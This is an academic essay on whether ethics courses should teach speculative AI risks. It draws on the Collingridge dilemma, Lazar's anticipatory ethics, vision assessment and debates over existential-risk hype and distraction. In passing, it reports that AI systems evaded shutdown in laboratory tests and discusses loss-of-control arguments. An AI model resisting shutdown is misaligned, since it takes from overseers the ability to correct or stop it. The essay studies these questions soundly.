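Waiting for evidence can also make harms harder to control. In a 1980 book, the technology researcher David Collingridge described a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

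Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets this out as a formal argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People can try to control a technology by predicting its consequences early, or by reacting to the consequences as they appear.
2. Early prediction fails because it is unreliable.
3. Late reaction fails because the technology has become too rigid.
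4. Either way, the attempt at control fails.

Collingridge's example is the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the harm from lead in petrol. Now the effects are easy to see but very hard to undo, partly because other technologies have come to depend on the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also points to a political obstacle, which is that groups form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it going.

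Defenders of early ethical analysis use the dilemma to argue against waiting for a finished product. Maslen, in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, says that ethical analysis is most useful in advance, so that policy decisions don't lag behind the technology, although she accepts limits to what ethicists can know. This challenges Nordmann's contrast between remote futures and developments that need attention now, since a technology may need attention now because it is unfinished.

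However, the dilemma does not refute him. Its second premise, that early prediction is unreliable, is close to his own complaint. His alternative, asking why anyone should accept a promise, is also possible early on. The dilemma therefore supports starting early, but it does not settle whether ethicists should start with forecasts.

Genus and Stirling find that writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of his work. He recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct rather than trying to make better forecasts. People could then discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and fix it at little expense. Choosing such technologies might mean building many small units instead of a few large ones, or keeping several options available. He also warned that experts who favour an established technology can shield it from criticism.

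His advice would make a useful class for future engineers, and students would not need a view about superintelligence to take part. They could consider a hospital buying an AI system to decide which patients doctors see first, and ask who would notice the system's errors and how soon. They could then ask whether the hospital would still have staff able to do the job if it switched the system off.

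Croy objects that keeping a technology correctable costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how serious the mistakes will be. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have worked out the cost of monitoring it either. Croy concludes that Collingridge gave up on prediction too completely. For most technologies, people know something about the effects before it is too late to act. In 1990, for example, people could predict the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could have predicted the effects of cars.

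The objection is especially strong for irreversible harms, because people cannot learn from an extinction and then correct the mistake. Anyone who wants to prevent one has to rely on some prediction, however uncertain. This is a reason to make forecasts, but it doesn't make the available ones more reliable.

The dilemma is a good reason for required courses to teach demonstrated tendencies, such as evading shutdown in laboratory tests, while developers and customers can still act on the causes. For harms that depend on systems nobody knows how to build, it supports early research and perhaps an elective, since engineering students have nothing to redesign yet.

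### Forty years of practice

A student who graduates at 22 and retires at 65 will work for 43 years. Even an excellent course on documented harms covers only the systems that existed when the student took it. The argument is that a course should also cover harms from later systems, because graduates will have to deal with them. Johnson and Romanis come close to this argument when they say that speculative work stops issues that may become redundant from taking all of people's attention. Anyone who argues this way denies, as Roache does, that present problems automatically deserve the time.

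The usual reply is that general skills stay useful longer than specific topics. Collingridge's example is a good test of this, because an engineer who graduated in 1908 would have retired around 1950, and no lecturer in 1908 could have covered leaded petrol. Genus and Stirling recount that the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s was Kehoe, whose findings came to determine the limit for safe exposure. That limit was wrong, and an engineer who had learned to ask who funded a finding and whether anyone independent had checked it would have been well placed to question it. A teacher could have taught that habit in 1908 using older cases.

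Some topics do last, though. Croy quotes a 1979 forecast by Patrick Suppes that by 2020 or shortly afterwards students would hold an intimate dialogue with "a sophisticated computer tutor". Chatbots arrived close to that date, and students now use them this way. A 1979 class on whether a machine should replace a tutor would have remained relevant for a whole career.

The technical details would not have lasted as well. In the approach Croy describes, researchers tried to identify the rules that good tutors follow and write them into a program. Today's chatbots learn from enormous amounts of text instead. A student who had prepared for the ethics of rule-based tutors would have known little about tutors that invent references. A course on advanced AI should therefore spend its time on questions that don't depend on one design.

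Self-driving cars show that people can also prepare for questions in the wrong order. The website Moral Machine asks the public whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash where someone must die. Johnson and Romanis present it as a way to settle a hard question before it becomes urgent. They also report that legal cases had so far mostly concerned the responsibility of human drivers. A lawyer or engineer trained on the crash dilemmas would have been ready for a later problem but not for those cases.

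These cases support teaching skills over topics, but students need something to practise a skill on. Students who study only finished cases know how each one ended, so they get little practice at deciding what to do under uncertainty. Old forecasts can provide some of that practice. A teacher could hand out Suppes's prediction along with a few from the same period that failed, ask students to rate them, and then reveal what happened. The length of a career is therefore a reason to require time on judging claims about the future, though not claims about extinction in particular.

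### Lazar's four conditions

Lazar (2025) makes the most developed case, and it is about AI from the start. His essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, defends anticipatory ethics, the attempt to identify a technology's ethical problems early enough to change its design or use. He concedes to critics that people predict complex social events badly, and that much of the theory of existential risk from AI is deterministic, because it treats the outcome as following from the technology whatever society does. He gives several examples of failed predictions that made the same mistake.

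He thinks anticipatory ethics is especially appropriate under four conditions:

1. The technology is progressing rapidly.
2. The gap between a research discovery and its use across society could be short.
3. The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
4. People have ways to influence the outcome in advance.

The first condition is easy to accept for AI. Lazar recalls that in mid-2022 people commonly described AI as a patchwork of narrow skills, where a system could beat anyone at chess but fail completely if the rules changed slightly. By 2025, general-purpose models could produce almost any kind of content. He also expects further progress because newer "reasoning" models can use more computation on harder problems and revisit earlier steps, while earlier language models used the same amount on every word and could not easily recover from a bad start.

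Lazar calls the second condition contentious. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that frontier research often takes a long time to become useful products. Lazar answers that companies can now deliver a new model to billions of people through a software update. By 2010, advances in predicting which adverts people would click on could go from an academic conference to 700 million Facebook users within months. Both sides have a point, because an update can put a model on every office computer overnight, but an insurer may need years to reorganise its work around it. Lazar's shorter gap applies to harms that require only access to a model, such as help with a cyberattack.

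The third condition depends on forecasting more than it appears to. To show that the stakes are high, Lazar mentions a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth and a decisive change in the balance between cyberattack and defence, both of which are projections. He only needs to show that such outcomes are possible, which is much easier than showing that they are likely, but a sceptic like Nordmann will still ask for evidence that they are technically possible.

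On the fourth condition, Lazar contrasts AI with cloning and medicine. An ethicist can advise on whether to permit a new treatment but cannot adjust its side effects, whereas the designers of an AI system can shape how it behaves. Few students will design a frontier model, but many more will choose, install or supervise one. A required course can best use the condition to select material, by covering the future hazards that its students will be able to influence.

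Lazar also wants ethicists to imagine good uses of AI, since companies will use general-purpose systems only for purposes that somebody has thought of. He complains that academics accept speculation about harms much more readily than speculation about benefits. A course that covered only future harms would have the same bias.

### Hazards instead of predictions

Lazar answers the charge of credulity by asking which features of a system would make particular good or bad outcomes more likely, given the society it enters, instead of asking what the overall effect of AI will be. These features are hazards and opportunities, and neither makes an outcome inevitable.

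Lazar uses the technological horizon to limit this exercise, holding relatively steady both what people know about present AI systems and present social, political and economic structures. If someone invents the AI system freely, almost anything could follow, and if they also invent the society around it, they have no basis for reasoning about the effects. Another practical drawback is that nobody can steer imaginary systems, except by shutting down AI research altogether.

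Lazar's main example is the AI agent built on a language model. Such agents might stall for years because they work in demonstrations but not reliably in practice. They might soon use a computer as well as a competent person does, or they might far surpass people. He thinks people can study each of these futures without deciding which is most likely. A few large platform companies already have considerable power over their users, and agents that do long tasks for people would probably strengthen these companies and concentrate power further. People can try to reduce this hazard, for instance by building agents controlled by their users instead of by a platform.

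Lazar describes his approach as basically equivalent to the "sociotechnical speculative ethics" of Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, says that ethics about the future is inevitably speculative because the technologies often don't exist yet. It was published by Google DeepMind, which develops AI models. That doesn't make the method wrong, but Nordmann and Rip noticed the same pattern among promoters of nanotechnology.

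Lazar's method keeps the "if" explicit, so it avoids the foreshortened conditional better than most of the work Nordmann criticised. But Lazar's claim that conditional projections cannot plausibly contribute to hype is too confident. The reception of Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence suggests that readers can overlook even a clearly stated condition. A lecturer who uses Lazar's method still has to repeat the condition, and it would help to check that students can state it.

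Lazar cites algorithmic discrimination as evidence that anticipating harms works. Researchers warned that careless use of machine learning would disadvantage minorities. He says the harm so far has been less severe than a reader of this literature might have feared, and he credits the warnings. His examples include racist labels in Google's photo software, search results for "black girls", and facial recognition that was less accurate for some groups. In each case, he says, researchers identified the problem early and the systems improved. He adds that wrongful arrests, even if few, have severe consequences for the people arrested.

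Lazar's example is weaker than he suggests. Harm would fall short of the warnings if they worked, but also if they were exaggerated. Telling which happened would require comparing places that acted on the warnings with places that didn't, and Lazar offers no such comparison. His examples also concern products already in use, whose faults people could test, and Nordmann never objected to that kind of work. So his argument supports teaching documented harms and demonstrated tendencies before they spread, but it provides almost no evidence that people can anticipate the harms of systems that don't exist.

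Lazar's treatment of AI agents is the most useful part of the essay for a required course. Graduates will decide what an agent may do without human approval, and students can discuss that decision using systems they can try out.

### Where the horizon lies

Lazar then asks whether the method extends to transformative AI, which he defines as AI that causes rapid, radical change in nearly every sector of society and has unprecedented capabilities that people cannot yet anticipate in detail. An example would be the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei expects to accelerate science. Lazar admits that predicting the effects of transformative AI is a little like predicting what someone would do with a genie and unlimited wishes. He thinks ethics beyond the horizon is generally a bad strategy, since it rarely leads to a specific recommendation and better evidence will make most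 of it redundant. But he believes transformative AI is within the horizon, and he describes three ways to reason about it.

The most cautious approach is to criticise somebody else's vision on its own terms. If a company says it will build safe superintelligence but has not considered how citizens would control it, people can object now, because a superintelligence could do everything its makers intended and still leave voters with nothing to decide. This objection is very close to Nordmann's question about why anyone should accept a promise. The approach would suit a professional ethics course because it requires no forecast.

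A bolder approach is to look for assumptions in moral and political theories that transformative AI would undermine. These theories generally assume that people are roughly equal in their abilities and depend on one another. An AI agent that counted as a moral person might copy itself a thousand times and then merge the copies. Students could ask what "one person, one vote" would mean for such an agent, or whether a promise made by one copy would bind the rest. A philosophy seminar is a good place to find where present theories would fail.

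The most ambitious approach is to construct a moral or political theory for a world with transformative AI. Lazar accepts that this is risky. He prefers theories that explain step by step how AI would change present institutions over those that describe society ten years after transformative AI arrives. But each step adds uncertainty, so the approach suits research or an advanced seminar better than a required course.

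The case for teaching about future harms depends on how far ahead we can usefully look. Lazar tests this by asking whether transformative AI will come from systems relevantly similar to today's, and whether the rest of the world will look more or less as it does now when it arrives. He answers yes to both, but acknowledges that reasonable experts disagree.

His reasons rely on part of the disputed forecast. He starts from a "non-trivial prospect" of transformative AI within a decade, and infers that it would probably resemble present systems and come from the companies that now lead the field. Someone who expects it in eighty years, or thinks it needs an unknown breakthrough, could accept his definition of the horizon and place transformative AI well beyond it. The definition is neutral, but applying it to transformative AI requires taking a side on when and how the technology will arrive.

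Another weakness of the appeal to similarity is that knowing how a system works is evidently not enough to know what its successors will be able to do. Lazar expects transformative AI to resemble present systems at least as closely as DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, resembles GPT-2, a language model from 2019. But he also recalls that many people once thought real competence with language would require artificial general intelligence, and they were wrong about what language models could learn to do.

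The two definitions are also in tension, because institutions stay relatively steady within the horizon, while transformative AI by definition changes nearly all of them quickly. Knowledge of present institutions would help people understand its arrival and perhaps the first year or two, but not much beyond that. Lazar partly recognises this when he says that holding the rest of the world constant becomes the riskier method for a technology that affects everything. But then he can no longer use the restriction that made his analysis of agents manageable.

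A teacher can avoid most of the circularity by including the assumptions in the question, for example by asking which hazards transformative AI would bring if it developed from present systems and arrived in a society like this one. People who disagree completely about the forecast can still answer that question together, which is enough to justify an optional seminar. Making the topic compulsory needs further justification, because the answer's value to students who did not choose the topic depends on how likely the assumptions are.

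## The case for teaching forecasts as claims to be examined

Forecasts about advanced AI have effects now, whether or not they come true. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount in *AI going rogue?* Students can study what such a warning asserts, what supports it and who issued it without first deciding whether it is correct. The third position would bring forecasts into ethics courses as claims for students to examine. Its main attraction is that the lesson keeps most of its value even if the forecast proves false.

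Teaching forecasts as claims to be examined also responds to Nordmann and Rip's worry that ethicists make a promise more credible by discussing it. Students who ask why anyone believes a forecast are less likely to assume the course endorses it just because it is on the syllabus, though nobody in this debate has tested this.

### Before applied ethics

Many supporters of this position work in technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely social effects to inform decisions about it. The best known is Armin Grunwald, a physicist turned philosopher who heads Germany's largest technology assessment institute, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. He replied to Nordmann and other critics of speculative ethics in 2010 and later restated the argument in a book chapter. He agrees with them that ethical judgments about technology depend on knowledge of its consequences, and that in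 fields such as human enhancement this knowledge is often close to guesswork. He concludes that speculation still has a place if people make clear what they know and what they are guessing, but he insists that reflection on speculative technology is never applied ethics.

A lecturer on hiring software can tell students what the software does and whom it rejects, and then ask whether an employer may use it. There are no comparable facts about superintelligence, so any verdict on it would be only as good as the guesses behind it. Grunwald therefore assigns such topics to what he calls explorative philosophy, which draws on epistemology (the study of knowledge), hermeneutics (the study of interpretation) and philosophical anthropology (the study of what human beings are).

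One claim students could examine is that AI will soon surpass people. In epistemology, they would ask which parts of the claim rest on evidence. In hermeneutics, they would ask what "surpass" means and why the claim matters so much to the people who make it. In anthropology, they would examine the view of human beings it assumes, which is roughly that a person is a bundle of measurable abilities that a machine can outscore. Someone who thinks that caring for a dying parent is closer to the centre of human life could accept every test result and still deny that a machine had surpassed anybody.

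*From Nanoethics to the Normativity of Technological Visions* (Ferrari, 2013) describes explorative philosophy as preparation for later applied ethics. That makes Grunwald's "never" easier to accept, because a topic can move from explorative philosophy to applied ethics. In 2010, an AI system that evaded shutdown was a thought experiment. Laboratories have since observed this behaviour, and whether to deploy a system that shows it is a normal question of applied ethics.

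Professional ethics courses are mostly applied ethics, but they already teach other skills that students need to apply ethics well, such as how to read an accident report. Grunwald's distinction is therefore not a good reason to keep forecasts out of them. A more serious worry is that students who only interpret forecasts may never ask what anyone ought to do. Grunwald made a similar complaint in 1999. As Grunwald and Frigo (2026) recall in *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?*, he argued that the ethics of technology had too little empirical grounding, while practitioners of technology assessment tended to present their work as neutral and leave its values undefended. Karlsruhe has since made technology assessment a minor subject and, from 2025, a possible major in several bachelor's degrees, with teaching on how it relates to ethics. This shows that universities can teach the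 two together, although it doesn't show what students learn.

Grunwald's later work supplies the missing normative argument. In *Assigning meaning to NEST by technology futures* (2017), where NEST stands for new and emerging science and technology, he argues that people give a new technology its meaning by telling stories about its future. Enhancement might make society fairer by evening out natural differences between people, or it might produce super-humans who compete for the best positions. These two stories about the same technology start very different debates. Because an early story can influence what people later count as a risk, Grunwald wants to hold the storytellers responsible for it now. He cites the view that forecasters are accountable for their forecasts much as people are for their promises.

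That comparison goes too far, because a person who breaks a promise has usually failed to do something within their power, while a careful and honest forecaster can still be wrong. It would be fairer to hold forecasters responsible for the evidence and reasoning behind their forecasts and for how confident they claim to be. The question of what forecasters are responsible for still belongs in an ethics course, and it is a practical one for engineers, who write forecasts throughout their careers in funding applications and product plans.

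### Taking a vision apart

Vision assessment examines what a technological vision asserts and how it affects the present. Nobody has access to the future, so analysts study the images of the future that people hold today, as Mehnert and Grunwald (2024) explain in *Hermeneutic technology assessment*. In Ferrari's account, the analyst first separates the vision into elements such as knowledge, uncertainties, ad hoc assumptions and values, and works out how the vision combines them. The analyst then judges how plausible each element is and compares the whole vision with rival ones.

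Analysts also study a vision's effects. Lösch, Böhle and colleagues (2019) point out in *Technology Assessment of Socio-Technical Futures* that visions of the future attract attention, justify decisions and influence funding and regulation. These visions always favour some options over others and can make the favoured one look inevitable. Some of the most powerful go unnoticed, such as the assumption that traffic will always mean cars. Lösch and colleagues want analysts to reveal the interests behind a vision and the alternatives it omits, including solutions that use simpler technology or none.

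The warning that von der Leyen repeated would make a good first exercise. The Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence warning in 2023, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Students will find almost no stated knowledge in it. It presupposes a risk of extinction but gives no probability, date or mechanism. The comparison with nuclear war suggests how large the risk is, and the call for priority is a value judgment. Nearly all of its support comes from the people who signed it. For the second step, the class would have to find the arguments elsewhere and compare them with another forecast, perhaps one in which harms from AI build up gradually and institutions have time to correct them.

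Students could then examine how the sentence has been used in politics. Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, report that Oliver Dowden, then the British deputy prime minister, quoted it to the United Nations General Assembly and called it an "expert consensus", although it is a statement about priorities. They object that he left out a large body of contrary work, and they are right, since a list of signatures doesn't show how many experts would have refused to sign.

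Nordmann distrusts vision assessment because it assumes that people can shape the future, an assumption he considers typical of the technological thinking he criticises. According to Ferrari, he proposes a "forensics" of wishing, in which scholars study the texts where people make promises but do not try to steer what happens next. In a classroom, the two approaches would begin in much the same way, but Nordmann's restriction would then become awkward for engineering students, whose job will be to shape technology. Lösch and 22 colleagues, including Nordmann and Grunwald, accept that people who assess futures also help to shape them, and ask those people to reflect on their own part. This partly answers Nordmann's objection.

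### The assumptions in 81 papers

Bareis and colleagues applied a similar analysis to academic writing on existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of scholarly publications, for English-language papers that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue AI". They found 233 items, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper, using a shared coding sheet.

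The researchers found that many papers defined AI by its competition with people, often in games such as chess and Go, and moved too quickly from success at one task to general ability. They see the same framing in the name of a well-known test for language models, Humanity's Last Exam. Many papers also linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and tended to assume that machines would acquire these. At this point, authors often switched from "AI" to "AGI" without properly defining "AGI".

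Swoboda and colleagues' version of the loss-of-control argument doesn't require a conscious machine. A student who meets the argument in a paper that mentions consciousness could cross out every reference to it and check whether the rest still holds.

Bareis and colleagues also found probabilities and dates throughout the sample. Several papers cited a survey in which experts on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. The philosopher Leonard Dung argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Another author put the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5%, and assumed that it would pose an existential risk as soon as it existed. Bareis and colleagues think that figures like these make speculation look objective and turn authors into "experts". This is plausible, but they did not test how readers respond. They also overlook that giving a number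 commits the forecaster to a specific claim. Over many forecasts, people can check whether events rated at 5% happen about one time in twenty, but nobody can check a warning of "grave danger" this way.

Almost none of the papers discussed the conditions that AI development depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics. One exception was by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that physical and economic limits would hinder runaway growth in machine intelligence. Bareis and colleagues want people to keep speculating, since it can free them from habits of thought, but to tie their speculation to constraints like these. That is good advice, but a paper that ignores chip supply may still reach a correct conclusion. A critic would have to show that a shortage would prevent the outcome or delay it for long.

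The way the researchers chose papers limits what their review can show. A search for "rogue AI" and "human extinction" will tend to find dramatic writing, and will miss technical work that describes the same problems in less dramatic terms. The researchers report results as "many" or "almost no", without counts, so readers can't tell whether an assumption appeared in 30 papers or 60. They took indexing in the two databases as a sign of quality, but they also cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and other work without peer review dominated the debate. The best arguments may therefore be outside the sample. The researchers acknowledge that critics, too, seem to publish elsewhere.

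They nevertheless conclude that existential risks from AI are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise. Their evidence does not support this. If the arguments in 81 papers are bad, they give readers little reason to believe the papers' conclusion, but that conclusion could still be true.

The review's closing checklist is more useful than its verdict. With it, readers can ask whether an author moves from AI to AGI and on what grounds, and whether the author expects capability to grow linearly, exponentially or depending on circumstances. Other questions cover ownership, infrastructure and regulation, and whether the author or their employer has an interest in drawing attention to AI. Students should put most of these questions to sceptics as well, because a forecast that progress will soon stall also needs grounds.

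### Who gains when AI sounds all-powerful

Warnings about advanced AI may help the companies building it attract investment. Westerstrand and colleagues argue that the more powerful a technology appears, the more money it is likely to attract. Their main example is Sam Altman, who has warned about existential risk from AGI while running OpenAI, a company whose mission is to build it. They also cite Elon Musk, who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development while apparently investing in an AGI company of his own. This behaviour is consistent with using fear as marketing, but also with believing that somebody will build a dangerous technology and wanting to be the one who does.

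Companies may also gain from rules made in response to a warning. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Grba (2025) describes how leading AI companies argue that only prominent firms with strong internal controls should get a licence, because others might not build AGI safely. Such a rule would reduce competition and might also reduce the danger. Westerstrand and colleagues cite reporting that OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law despite Altman's public calls for regulation.

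A third suspicion is that worrying about extinction is convenient for companies. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the effects of AI on people's rights. They take long-term risks seriously but reject AGI as the sole focus. They argue that existential risk doesn't threaten anyone's business model, because profits are safe if AI remains controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. A company can therefore look responsible by funding safety research while avoiding responsibility for the harm it does now.

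The argument considers the catastrophe but not the cost of preventing it. The Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety tests and legal liability on large AI developers. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Bareis and colleagues cite the bill as an example of alarmist influence on policy, but it also shows that warnings about catastrophe can lead to proposals that would cost companies money.

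Loi and colleagues also make criticisms that do not depend on who profits. They say that many writers treat AGI as a fixed fact to which policy must adapt, when it is an outcome that people could promote or avoid. They also object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. Longtermists justify this by multiplying a small probability by an enormous number of future people. A 1% chance of saving a trillion future lives, for instance, counts as ten billion lives, more than everyone now alive. Loi and colleagues reply that the probability is usually an opinion, and that the calculation leaves out rights and dignity because they cannot be multiplied.

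These are reasonable objections to longtermism, but people can worry about extinction without being longtermists. The death of the eight billion people now alive would be terrible on almost any moral view, so students who reject the argument about a trillion future lives still have to decide what they think about the risk of extinction.

Claims that AI is safe can be profitable too. Bareis and colleagues say that Marc Andreessen, among others, helped to move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. That is hard to reconcile with his manifesto, which condemns any slowing of AI. Venture capitalists like him have an obvious interest in persuading governments not to slow it down. A class that considered only the financial motives behind warnings would miss this. If companies can profit both from sounding dangerous and from sounding safe, students cannot use the profit motive to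 determine which description is accurate.

### Who pays for the teaching

The same question applies to the courses themselves. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with roots in the effective altruism movement, directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its technology policy fellowship also placed a fellow with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, shortly before he became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Grba adds that technology entrepreneurs have amply supported existential risk studies. So people with a definite view of the future pay for research and policy expertise. But Loi and colleagues give no figures for university courses or student groups on AI safety, and readers cannot infer from research grants who pays for those. They also give no total for research on present harms, so readers cannot tell from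 the $336 million how lopsided the funding is.

When a teacher does know who funds a course, the terms of the funding matter more than the funder's name. A funder might choose the lecturer or approve the reading list. It could also have a large influence without interfering in any class. If one charity pays for seminars on extinction and nobody pays for seminars on welfare algorithms, students will be offered more seminars on extinction, however honest each lecturer is.

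Courses on present harms deserve the same scrutiny. Suppose a company that sells hiring software pays for a module on fairness. Everything in the module may be true, but the company would still have reason to prefer that students learn to see discrimination as a flaw better software can fix, rather than discuss whether employers should use such software at all. Students are unlikely to notice the omission unless someone asks them which questions the module leaves out.

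The advocates of examining forecasts have interests as well. Grunwald, Ferrari, Heil and several of their co-authors have worked at Karlsruhe, and an institute that assesses technological visions benefits when governments believe such assessment is needed. A German federal ministry funded the review by Bareis and colleagues. AlgorithmWatch works mainly on current AI systems and benefits when the public pays attention to them. These interests don't make the advocates' arguments wrong, and the same applies to the interests and arguments of the people they criticise.

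### Interest and truth

The main objection to this position is that knowing who profits from a claim does not settle whether it is true. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works, and the drug may work. Grba's paper shows how easily criticism can lose sight of the claim itself. He recounts the conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and prominent effective altruist, for fraud and related crimes. The case may reflect on how effective altruists judge people, but it has no bearing on whether an AI system could escape human control.

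Westerstrand and colleagues are more careful. They borrow three tests from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas: whether a statement is true, whether the speaker is sincere, and whether the statement is right by the norms of its setting. A statement can pass one test and fail another. They concede that some people who warn of extinction are sincere, and that public statements are limited evidence of motives. But they don't keep the tests separate. After arguing that the extinction claim is illogical, they ask whether its supporters really believe it, although people often sincerely believe illogical things.

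Their case on the first test is also weaker than they suppose. They argue that intelligence and consciousness depend on meaning, bodies and shared social life, so nobody can explain them by the physical workings of a brain or expect them to emerge from computation. Even if they are right, a system that understands nothing could still find a flaw in a bank's software and exploit it. The danger depends on what the system can do, and philosophers could explain consciousness without answering that question.

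The best reply to the main objection is that a speaker's interest affects how much their word is worth as evidence. Few students can check a forecast about AI for themselves, so they rely partly on what experts say. An expert's warning is strong evidence only if the expert would probably have kept quiet had there been no danger. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

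In an invented example, a student starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. A company head who gains from sounding important would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. The warning is 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so the student should multiply the odds by 1.5, which raises the estimate to about 14%. A scientist with nothing to gain would issue a warning 60% of the time if the danger were real but only 10% of the time if it were not. This warning is six times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise the student's estimate from 10% to 40%.

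The company head's financial interest makes the warning much weaker evidence of danger, but does not make it evidence of safety. Even if the company head would have said the same thing whether or not the danger was real, the student should keep their estimate at 10%. Lowering it to 5% on learning that the speaker owns shares is the mistake this kind of teaching is most likely to encourage.

An author's or sponsor's stake in a conclusion matters less when students can examine the grounds for it directly. Anyone can look for a gap in the loss-of-control argument, whoever wrote it, and independent researchers can repeat a shutdown experiment if they have access to the system. It therefore makes sense for a class to study the argument and evidence first, and to ask about sponsors only for the parts that students have to take on trust. Those parts are large for advanced AI, because much of the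 evidence about how fast capabilities are growing comes from the companies that build the systems, which have the most at stake in the answer.

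## Whether future risks displace present harms in courses and in public attention

Critics of research on existential risk often argue that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from people whom AI systems are harming now, without claiming that the research's forecasts are false. Nordmann made a similar complaint about scarce ethical concern, but he had no measurements to support it. Researchers have since tested how warnings about extinction affect the public's worries and counted what ethics courses teach, and they have found little sign that future risks displace present harms in either. But most of the course counts are too old or too small to settle the matter, and fitting another topic into a course is much harder than worrying about another risk.

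### The distraction argument

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and the falling sky* that existential risk diverts attention from immediate threats because it grabs headlines. They describe five kinds of present harm: biased algorithms, confident falsehoods from chatbots, the displacement of creative work, misinformation and threats to privacy. For example, medical scientists found that the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. An American court fined a lawyer $5,000 for submitting a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had made up.

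Jecker and colleagues complain that people who discuss extinction by AI rarely mention other threats (nuclear weapons, climate change, drug-resistant infections) or the good that AI might do, such as helping to find new antibiotics. They think it is inconsistent to halt AI development because of existential risk while doing little about nuclear weapons. A teacher can use this point by covering other threats in a week on existential risk, alongside AI or instead of it.

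The paper offers little evidence that warnings about future risks divert attention from present harms. Much of it concerns who issues the warnings and what interests they have, which does not show where anyone's attention went. It also cites a poll of 1,600 scientists that the journal *Nature* conducted in 2023, the year of the best-known extinction warnings. In the poll, 58% said that AI tools can entrench bias in data, and 55% thought they could make fraud easier. These scientists were evidently still aware of present problems, but the poll was about AI in science, so it is weak evidence about anyone else.

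Jecker and colleagues recommend a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other urgent concerns. This is sensible advice for a society, but it is harder to follow in a course because each added subject needs class time.

The law professor Ryan Calo responded to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning of 2023 in the magazine Undark. He accepts that people could in theory attend to both immediate and long-term concerns. But he argues that promoting speculative risks has a large opportunity cost in practice, because money and attention are finite and whatever goes to those risks can't go to other problems. He notes that the warning itself asked for reducing the risk of extinction to be a "priority".

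Like Loi and colleagues, Calo suspects that the industry prefers a hypothetical threat because it is cheaper to address than present harms. He expected warnings about such a threat to lead to little more than vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, but California's safety bill, SB 1047, called for much more.

He is right that attention is finite, but that doesn't show which topics lose attention to future risks. Someone who spends ten minutes reading about extinction might otherwise have read about facial recognition, or about something unrelated to AI, such as football. The distraction argument holds only if people would otherwise have spent that time on AI's present harms.

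### The premises and the objections to them

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews. In a shortened form, it runs as follows:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they call for self-regulation, helps AI companies to frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI when they propose laws.
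2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. The discussion therefore distracts from those harms.

They find the first premise largely unsupported. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than warnings about extinction do. Executives have also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down, so the prominence of AI executives probably comes from the power they already have.

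The claim that future risks distract companies and politicians from present harms also has little support. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, the company's head called the results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk.

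Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention and resources given to one topic are not always taken from another. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a company might talk only about abstract future systems and play down the harm its products do now. Some measures also help with only one kind of risk. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent loss of control.

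One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. The institute has an obvious interest in the conclusion that worrying about extinction doesn't harm other causes. Readers can check the paper's logic, but they have to trust its authors more for the choice of examples. A few cases about one company and one governor can refute the claim that present harms no longer get attention, but they cannot show how much attention those harms would have received without the concern about extinction.

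One of the paper's own examples may support the critics. The British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 emphasised existential risk, which Swoboda and colleagues defend as normal for an international meeting about a global problem. That may well be so, but a summit lasts only a few days, so its organisers have to leave some topics out.

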